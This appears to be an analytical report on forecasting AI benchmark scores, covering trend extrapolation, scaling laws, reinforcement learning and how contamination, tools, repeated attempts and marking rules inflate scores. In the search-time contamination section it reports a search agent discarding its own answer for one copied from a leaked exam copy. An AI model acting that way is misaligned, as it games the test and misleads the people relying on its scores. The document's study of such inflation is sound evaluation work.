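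A rough two-step forecast of GPQA scores can start from two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index value of 130, scored 59.4%, and o1, with a value of 142.7, scored 77.3%, so each index point added about 0.067 to the log-odds. If the index rose by 8 points in the year after o1's release in December 2024, the forecast GPQA score for December 2025 would be 85%. If it rose by 15 points, the forecast would be 90%. Nearly doubling the assumed pace of progress raises the forecast by only five percentage points because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%.

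Both forecasts were too low. GPT-5.2 Pro's index value was 155.1, which converts to 89%, but its actual score was 93.2%. Even a perfect forecast of the index value would have been off by more than four points here, entirely because of the second step. The example also makes forecasting look easier than it would have been, since Epoch AI calculated these index values later, partly from GPQA scores.

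### Faster progress since 2024

The index has risen faster since about 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calculated it for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet. In the best fit, they met in April 2024, and the slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend, and a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The data therefore support some speed-up fairly well, but not a precise date or size.

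Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added three more measures: an index of mathematics tests, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the time horizon published by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the measures that sped up, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

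Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, including some that grow without limit, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a growth rate. This makes it hard to forecast two years ahead, because curves that are similar for the past and the next six months can be very far apart by then.

In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Extending the trend line to 1 January 2027 gives an index value of about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. The record in those data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. No model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line was at 164.5, but a two-month pause is well within the normal scatter. The interval allows for that scatter and for uncertainty about the slope, but not for a possible change in the trend itself.

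A rise in the index also doesn't guarantee a higher score on a particular exam. GPT-5.5 is about four points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index, but its developer reported a slightly lower GPQA score for it.

### How much depends on the forecaster's choices

A forecast based on the three early GPQA scores depends heavily on which two the curve passes through. For December 2025, a plain logistic curve through the first and third scores gives 98%, one through the second and third gives more than 99%, and one through the first and second gives 93%, which is almost exactly right. That last curve was accurate mostly by luck. In September 2024 it would have looked like the worst of the three, because it gave 68% for that month and o1 scored 77.3%.

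The end point can matter even more. The HLE projection of 83% for November 2026 used Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% as the last score in the series. Ending with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier and which scored 26.5%, lowers the projection to 63%, much closer to what happened. Forecasters are most likely to update their charts just after an impressive release, when a line through the latest point will be steepest.

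Using only the best score at each date can also exaggerate the trend. Every score contains some luck, and the top score among many models tends to be a lucky one. If ten models are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points above their true level. As companies release more models, the record can creep up even if ability stays the same. This matters little when scores are rising by thirty points a year, but quite a lot when the leaders on GPQA are within a point of each other.

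More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two tracked the best available result day by day. The main conclusions held each time, so the speed-up since 2024 is probably not just a result of how Epoch AI picked the models.

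Growth in the index sped up, so the premise that nothing has broken the trend is false for it. Adding 8 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have given a forecast of about 146 for June 2026. The record by then was 162.5, so the forecast would have been too low by about two years' progress at the old rate. Pimpale and colleagues, whose data came almost entirely from models older than o1, warned that the new reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

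A break in the trend is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, notes that its test for acceleration looks for a single turning point, while real accelerations may be more gradual. Progress may have accelerated again recently. METR judged in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to the website Globaia, though METR also said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

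Faster progress in one field may not carry over to others. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check. GPQA and HLE both have checkable answers, so scores on them may well have benefited, but this also makes them a poor guide to expert work that is harder to check.

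Extrapolation is least useful on a test where every model still scores near the bottom. The differences between such scores are mostly noise, so they give no usable slope, and the two-step method has no rising part of the curve from which to estimate the conversion. But forecasts would be most valuable on these tests, because scores can rise suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is an example, though it tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles rather than expert questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on it, according to it-daily. About two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% for the next model.

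## Why more compute and training should raise scores

A trend line can't show why scores rise or what might stop them. Developers do have an explanation, and it rests on four premises:

- Developers will keep spending more on compute, the arithmetic that chips carry out to train and run models.
- More training compute makes a model better at predicting text, by an amount that researchers can estimate in advance.
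- A model that predicts text better gets more questions right, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add to this.
- Expert question sets suit these methods because software can check the answers.

The premise about spending is the easiest to support in the short run. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, having raised its guidance from $190 billion in July (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows about tenfold every two and a half years.

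### Compute and prediction error

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its error on that token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The error is zero if the model was certain and right. Averaged over a large body of text, it follows a scaling law:

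*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

Here *L* is the average error, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are numbers that researchers fit to smaller training runs. *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because even a perfect reader can't always guess a writer's next word.

Suppose *E* is 1.70, the removable part of the error is now 0.50, and α is 0.15. These numbers are invented to show how the law behaves.

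| Training compute | Removable error | Total error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.50 | 2.20 | 11% |
| 10 times | 0.35 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 0.18 | 1.88 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining removable error, about 29% here, so halving that error takes roughly a hundred times the compute. Under this law, progress stays steady only if compute keeps multiplying.

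The gain from 11% to 15%, which may seem small for a thousandfold increase in cost, is an average over very different tokens. Almost any model can predict the second half of a common phrase, while predicting the number at the end of a worked physics solution may require doing the physics. Developers hope that the average improvement includes progress on tokens like that number, but these are a small share of all text, so the average doesn't show how much progress models have made on them.

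### From prediction error to correct answers

This step is the weakest in the argument, and researchers have got quite different results when they tested it. A team at Apple had one of the better ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped prediction error and related compute directly to the score *Q*, written as a fraction:

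−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counted as zero. If a model scores 40% and α is 0.2 (another invented number), ten times the compute would raise the score to 56%, a hundred times to 69% and a thousand times to 79%. Unlike a plain power law for the score, this formula can produce an S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, fitted the formula to the smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Over twelve tests, the average error was about two percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The predictions were impressively accurate, but the tests were far easier than GPQA and the biggest model had only 17 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.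 Like a trend line, the formula can't predict scores on a new exam until models start getting some of it right, and the researchers excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study's data on 46 tasks. As prediction error fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend.

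Small changes in method could also reverse a result. When Lourie and colleagues measured prediction error on web text, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The order flipped when they measured prediction error on computer code instead. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, showed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an up-and-down pattern in those of another group, which had offered fewer answer choices.

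These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Apple team kept the training recipe nearly constant and changed the scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same prediction error and mix of training data tend to have similar abilities, even if their architectures differ. Rival developers use different data and methods, and each changes its own between models. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which used models from many developers, predictions of test scores from training compute were typically off by 10.2 points, compared with 6.8 for predictions from general ability. So a developer can probably predict its next model's performance fairly well if it changes little besides the scale, but this is harder for outsiders comparing companies.

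Better forecasting methods may narrow the gap. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its errors on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model a finished expert solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example whether the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step when given the previous ones. Their 80 measures vary in how they score a token and in which tokens count most.

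They tried this on 18 models and six hard tests, including GPQA, using expert solutions from three strong open models. They tuned a combination of the measures on four tests, then used it to rank the models on the other two. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for prediction error on ordinary web text. On GPQA the figures were 0.87 and 0.25 respectively, which suggests that general prediction error is a very weak guide to which of two differently trained models is better at graduate-level science.

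Forecasting models' scores is harder than ranking the models. Patel and colleagues followed a single model through its pretraining and used the first 80,000 steps to predict its results at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Their method's typical error over ten tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on prediction error and 5.5 for those based on compute, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten. All ten were relatively easy multiple-choice tests. None of these studies shows that a forecaster can predict a future score on something like HLE from a much smaller training run. Patel and colleagues' method also needs the probabilities that a model gives to each token, so only its developer could apply it to an unreleased model.

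### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including wrong answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for being right. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup, in which the model writes 16 solutions to the same maths problem and software marks each final answer. If four are correct and earn one point each, the average is 0.25, so the correct solutions are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the reasoning in the four correct solutions more likely and that in the other twelve less likely.

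If all 16 of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, an ability that comes from pretraining. Reinforcement learning also needs only questions with reliable answers, which is what an expert question set contains.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how the gains grow. They found that the score *R* follows an S-shaped curve:

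*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. If *B* is 1, the model makes 75% of its possible gain at three times *C*mid and 90% at nine times. In their largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's score on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training followed the extended curve closely.

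Changing the training method moved the ceiling, however. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings too. A curve that flattens may therefore show only the limit of one training method. It is also hard to tell from the data whether a ceiling exists at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted one curve with a ceiling and one without to the same training runs. Both described the observed scores well and would differ only at levels of compute that nobody had tried.

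Models can also use more compute while answering. A model that reasons at greater length can check its steps and abandon a bad approach, and reinforcement learning teaches it to do this well. Google raised the maximum output for Gemini 4 Argon from 64,000 tokens to a million. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said this allowed more depth on tough problems, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

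Training and extra compute at test time seem to reinforce each other. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, additional attempts raised the chance of at least one success, and raised it faster for models with more training.

Longer reasoning costs more money, but an exam has relatively few questions. Running HLE on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 cost Artificial Analysis about $2,200, or roughly a dollar per question, the highest cost for any model it had evaluated. A developer seeking a record score could easily pay ten times that, even if few customers would.

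### Questions that need facts

A FrontierMath problem usually contains everything needed to solve it apart from standard mathematics, so a model may solve it by reasoning for long enough. But the HLE question about hummingbirds asks how many tendons a tail bone supports, and a model that never learned this is unlikely to work it out, however long it reasons.

Models pick up most of their facts in pretraining and store them in their parameters, so bigger models should know more. Artificial Analysis finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, among models whose parameters are public. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude Fable 5's size, but the model beat the previous leader on that test by seven points, mainly by getting more questions right. Artificial Analysis took this as a hint that Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public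 models. Its price, double that of Claude Opus 4.8, also suggests that it may be larger.

Fable 5 also did well on HLE. Artificial Analysis gave it 53% at launch (it has also reported 55.5%), more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. We would expect such a lead if many HLE questions depend on obscure facts and larger models know more of them. But this is only one model, and larger models also tend to reason better, so the lead could have come from either knowledge or reasoning.

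Kimi K2 Thinking's HLE score nearly doubled when it could use tools, including web search. One possible explanation is that it had often lacked facts that it could look up, but some of the gain may have come from running code.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning should help with HLE's many mathematics questions. If the link with size holds for HLE, progress on the more factual questions would depend on larger models, which developers train less often, or on letting the model search. Scores without tools should then rise unevenly, with jumps when a developer releases a much bigger model. GPQA falls in between, because its questions usually require both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

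### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Sceptics' first argument comes from the scaling law itself. Progress at a constant rate requires compute to keep multiplying, and spending can't multiply for long once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Investors are already nervous. Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day this autumn over its spending plans, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Even a company with unlimited money would have to wait for chip factories and power plants, which take years to build.

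Data could run short before money does. A more detailed form of the scaling law, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, splits the removable error into two parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. If developers run out of good new text, *D* stops growing and the last term stops shrinking, however large the model is. This would hurt performance most on obscure facts, which few documents mention. Reinforcement learning also needs new material. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 maths problems. As models improve, they learn nothing more from easy problems, so experts have to write harder ones with correct answers.

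Reinforcement learning may also have given developers a one-off boost. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, which came out months earlier. Developers could increase it this quickly because they had started from so little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would make the two equal. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute, which takes two and a half years to grow tenfold at the pace in the 2022 estimate. If the S-shaped curve is right, each increase would also bring smaller gains.

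So far the results have contradicted the sceptics. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep working through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that all four have kept working so far. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI notes that the faster growth in its capability index roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

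This is strong evidence that none of the limits had stopped progress by late 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning was a one-off boost would also have expected very fast gains while it lasted, so the past two years fit both that view and Todd's. Knowing the current share of reinforcement learning in training budgets would help to distinguish them, but the leading developers don't generally publish it.

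A slowdown would also affect the exams differently. FrontierMath scores have little room left to rise in any case, while HLE scores have plenty. If many of the remaining HLE questions require knowing facts, answering them depends on bigger models and more data, and the arguments about cost and scarce text apply most directly there.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers might get around some of these limits if AI did more of their research. Better algorithms have much the same effect as extra compute, because they let a company train a stronger model on the same chips. Individual improvements are usually modest. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, made one key component of Gemini 23% faster, Xataka reports. Even if that had sped up all of training by 23%, the removable error in the example above would have fallen by only about 3%. To change the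 trend in scores, AI would have to keep finding improvements like this faster than human researchers were already finding them.

Google's own evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The technology site iXBT describes the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index based on 92 tests had grown by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed work by a person, and people chose the research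 directions and diagnosed training failures.

Only about six months of data followed the April dividing line, so the test could easily have missed a real speed-up of 30%. At the time, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a discussion of Argon that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, according to iXBT.

In an interview with the Financial Times published on 30 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed Google's faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop the next AI (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Xataka reports that he did not explain how Google does this, and that he also credited investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier.

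Kavukcuoglu's account and the October report may both be right. Google had released three more models since Argon, and AI could be saving its engineers a lot of time on code while experiments still take as long as before. But for now the report deserves more weight, because it was based on numbers and Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that has to justify $205 billion of spending to worried shareholders. Google could resolve most of the disagreement by publishing how fast the same index has grown since September.

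## Score gains that do not come from greater ability

A forecast of higher scores can come true even if models get no better at the subject. Scores also depend on whether a model has seen the questions before, what it may use while answering, and how the evaluator calculates the score. One rough way to judge a gain is to ask whether it would recur on new questions of the same kind.

| Cause | How it raises the score | Would the gain carry over to new questions? |
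|---|---|---|
| Contamination in training | The model learned the exam's questions or answers from its training data | No |
| Contamination through search | The model finds the exam's answers online during the test | No |
| Added tools | The model looks up facts or runs code | Yes, for users with the same tools |
| Many attempts | The evaluator keeps the best or most common of several answers | Yes for the most common answer, but nobody can pick the best one without an answer key |
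| Training aimed at the exam | The developer trains the model on questions in the same style | Partly, and mostly to similar exams |
| Changes in marking | The evaluator counts the same answers differently | Only under the new rules |

### Exam questions in the training data

Developers train models on a large part of the public internet, which includes many copies of exam questions. A model trained on a question and its answer may simply reproduce the answer. Outsiders can't check this directly without the training data, so they look for indirect signs.

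Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for three such signs on MMLU, the older multiple-choice exam. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects, 513 in total, and searched the web for the start of each. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 71 questions, or 13.8%. In philosophy they flagged 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

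This step did not involve a model, so a flag means only that the question is on the web. A model may not have been trained on that page, or may be able to answer the question without it. The search can also miss pages that were in the training data, so Reddy M and Karmakar treat 13.8% as a lower bound on exposure.

They estimate that contamination added about 4 points to a reported accuracy of 74%. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy × share flagged × 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.041), not by comparing models' scores on flagged and unflagged questions. The estimate is close to the largest possible value. Removing the flagged questions could lower the score by at most 4.2 points, because even if models had got all of them right, they would have scored (0.74 − 0.138)/0.862, or 69.8%, on the rest.

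The other two tests were run on six models. In one, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions, since a model with legal knowledge should be able to answer a legal question however it is phrased. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described key names instead of giving them. The drop could mean that the models had memorised the original wording, but rewording can also make a question harder or less clear. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the original questions.

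In the last test, Reddy M and Karmakar hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked the model to fill it in. This flagged 72.5% of the questions. They put the odds of guessing a hidden word at about 0.002%, which assumes models pick words at random, but pretraining teaches them to predict words from context. If the options are north, south, east and a blank, a model can write "west" without having seen the exam. Running the same test on newly written questions would have shown how many flags come from good guessing.

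One model's results also suggest a fault in the testing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above chance, and never filled in a hidden word correctly, while the other five models did so at least half the time. R1 did much better than GPT-4o on HLE, so it seems more likely that Reddy M and Karmakar's software failed to read its answers. They attribute the results to an unusual form of memorisation instead. Overall, they give good reason to think that models could have seen many MMLU questions, but only weak evidence of how many points this added to the models' scores.

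### Finding the answers during the test

Contamination through search is easier to study, because an evaluator can record every page a model opens. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on HLE, GPQA and a set of short factual questions. For about 3.4% of HLE questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, the agent had worked out a different answer but replaced it with the one in the copy.

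The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, one agent by more than 20 points, but the questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. This is much stronger evidence that access raised the scores than a search hit is, because only the access changed. But these questions are only 3.4% of the exam, so the drop lowers the overall score by about half a point.

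Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.3% on HLE with Hugging Face unblocked. If that run used "heavy" mode, access to Hugging Face added only 0.3 points, rather than the more than six it would have added in the ordinary setting with tools. The half-point above makes the smaller gain look more likely, although Kimi may have searched differently from Perplexity's agents.

On GPQA, the agents' overall scores were almost the same with and without search. They apparently didn't need search for most of the questions they could answer.

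Finding a likely source of exam questions doesn't always lead an agent to the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Alibaba on six medical question sets, including 149 questions from HLE. For 72 of the 149, the search results included a page that looked like a source of exam questions. The agent opened a page containing the answer for only three questions, and it got all three right.

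Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores on these HLE questions by up to 4%. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious page came up. The three leaked answers can't explain the whole gap, because excluding those questions lowers the overall score only to 23.3%.

Far more of the answers to older exams can be found online. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions copied by many websites, the same agent found answers to about 24% of the questions. A model may not need the leaked answers, though. Gemini Deep Research, Google's search agent, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have changed very few of its answers.

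### HLE's hidden questions

Phan and colleagues, who organised HLE, tried to remove questions that could be answered by searching online. They looked for questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it. People then checked each one and dropped those whose answers were easy to find.

The exam also has a private set of questions, similar in quality and difficulty to the public ones. A model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the private ones. A larger private set could detect smaller differences. If it had 500 questions (an invented number), the margin of error on the difference would be about five points for a model scoring near 50%, which is small enough to detect heavy memorisation but not a leak that raised the score by half a point.

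Outsiders can't make this comparison because the organisers' leaderboard page doesn't report scores on the private set. In September 2026 the organisers also moved some of the private questions into HLE-Rolling, the revised version of the exam, so those questions can no longer serve as a secret check. For now the main safeguard is that *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately in a table, because their developers had access to the questions.

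### Tools and extra attempts

Most of the improvement in models' HLE scores from using tools is probably legitimate. In June 2026 Anthropic published scores with and without tools for several models, including Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners.

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Gain in points |
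|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Tools added 13 points to Grok 4's score and 21 to Kimi K2 Thinking's in 2025, so the gain may be shrinking as models know more on their own. It is still large enough to distort a trend line. GPT-5.5 with tools scores higher than Opus 4.8 without them, and a forecaster who mixed the two kinds of score would mistake a change of settings for progress. HLE's organisers said models could pass 50% by the end of 2025, and whether they were right depends partly on whether scores with tools count.

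A forecast about what models can do should use scores without tools. Chen et al. (2026) point out that the difficulty of a test with web access changes as people add, edit and remove pages. Developers also set different limits. With tools on Phan and colleagues' exam, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens, while Mythos 5 could use one million. This may be why the newer model scores higher without tools but very slightly lower with them.

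Leak checks also affect scores. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had another model read every transcript, and counted an answer as wrong if the model had taken it from such a site. A developer that skipped these checks would get a slightly higher score. Scores with tools are better for predicting what a customer will get from a product, as long as the forecast fixes the tools and the token limit.

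The software around a model can matter even more than search. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, which kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Evaluators can also let a model try each question several times. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its expected score is 40% with one try. With nine tries, it is 99% if any correct answer counts, but only 27% if the evaluator uses voting, which keeps the most common answer. If the model were right 60% of the time, voting over nine tries would raise its expected score to 73%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those where one wrong answer is more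 common than the right one. Counting any correct answer always helps, but the evaluator needs the answer key to tell which attempt was correct, so a user with a new question doesn't get this benefit.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how the scoring rule affects results on easy questions, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four attempts at a family was enough, and averaged 85.8% when all four attempts had to succeed.

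### Practising for the exam and changing the marking

A developer can prepare a model for an exam without showing it the questions. The simplest gain comes from teaching it the answer format. A little of this training could have fixed the formatting failures that lost some older models many points in Epoch AI's tests, without teaching them any science. Reinforcement learning on questions with short, checkable answers prepares a model much more, because GPQA and HLE use the same kind of question. The resulting gain probably comes partly from better general reasoning and partly from habits that only help in exams, such as ruling out unlikely options, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

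Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of the size of such gains. Alibaba trained one of its general models further to make its search agent. With search turned off, this training raised the score on the 149 HLE questions from 12.8% to 15.4%, or four more correct answers. Turning search on added another fourteen. Wang and colleagues attribute the first gain to better reasoning, but it could also have come from familiarity with the style of question.

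Marking also varies. HLE's organisers mark answers with o3-mini, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. Phan and colleagues warn that different judges may disagree on borderline questions, such as how precise a number has to be. Correcting errors in the answer key can also raise a model's score without any change to the model.

Sometimes the set of questions changes. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* ranks models on the 86% of questions that have no image. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond in its main index. A forecast that mentions only "the HLE score" could refer to any of these sets.

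### Claude Fable 5's refusals

Claude Fable 5 shows how much marking rules can change a score. Anthropic screened every prompt to the model with classifiers, programs that detect sensitive topics such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Flagged questions never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. Most evaluators used a programming interface, which returned a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

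Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, which the firm used because refusals were so common. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

The lower score is 110 correct answers out of 198 questions. If both scores come from the same runs, the gap of 37.6 points means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 75 questions that Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 would then have refused at least 38% of the exam. If Opus 4.8 got 93% of the refused questions right, Fable 5 refused about 40% of the exam and was right on about 93% of the questions it did answer (0.556/0.596).

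| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 93.18% | A service in which Opus 4.8 answers about two questions in five |
| 55.56% | How often someone who can use only Fable 5 gets a correct answer |
| About 93% (estimate) | Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it accepts, which leave out nearly all the biology |
| 94.1% | The underlying model's ability, from Anthropic's own test of Mythos 5 |

The last figure is the one to use in a forecast about ability, though outsiders can't check it because Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public. The second is a fair measure of what some customers received, but a poor measure of how much science the model knows. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, which would change the 55.56% even if the model stayed the same.

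A score that includes answers from a fallback model can rise because that model got better. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals were still frequent in September, and that the firm used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback alongside Opus 4.8. Part of any gain over Fable 5 on biology questions may therefore come from Opus 5.

Refusals affect HLE less. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis tested it. If those refusals had been counted as wrong answers, the model's launch score of 53% would have been between 44% and 53%. The Center for AI Safety's figure of 46.8% is within that range, so refusals alone could explain the difference between the two scores, although other settings may also differ.

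### Checking whether a gain is real

New questions are the most direct check on memorisation, because a model can't have learned answers that nobody had published when its training data ended. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, held after it had collected almost all of the model's training data. Mythos 5 scored 99.8%, compared with 96.7% for Opus 4.8 and 69.3% for Opus 4.7. The contest requires written proofs, so practice at producing short answers can't explain much of the improvement, although AI models marked the proofs.

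Fresh tests are usually small, however. On 71 problems drawn from mathematics papers of March and April 2026, Mythos 5 scored 78.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 71.8%. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so Mythos 5's lead could easily be luck. New batches can also be harder or easier than old ones, which makes it risky to draw a trend line through their scores.

Questions about facts can also become easier for newer models, even if the answer key never leaks. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a test of models on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require web searches. One model still answered 44.5% of them without internet access, because newer models had learned the facts in training. The researchers' alternative, LiveBrowseComp, uses time-bound questions and keeps its material up to date.

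Private question sets can stay the same for years, which makes them better suited to forecasting. On RiemannBench, a set of 25 unpublished mathematics problems owned by Surge AI, Mythos 5 scored 55%, Mythos Preview 43% and Opus 4.8 34%. The three models rank in the same order on HLE without tools, which makes it less likely that Mythos 5's lead there comes entirely from memorised answers.

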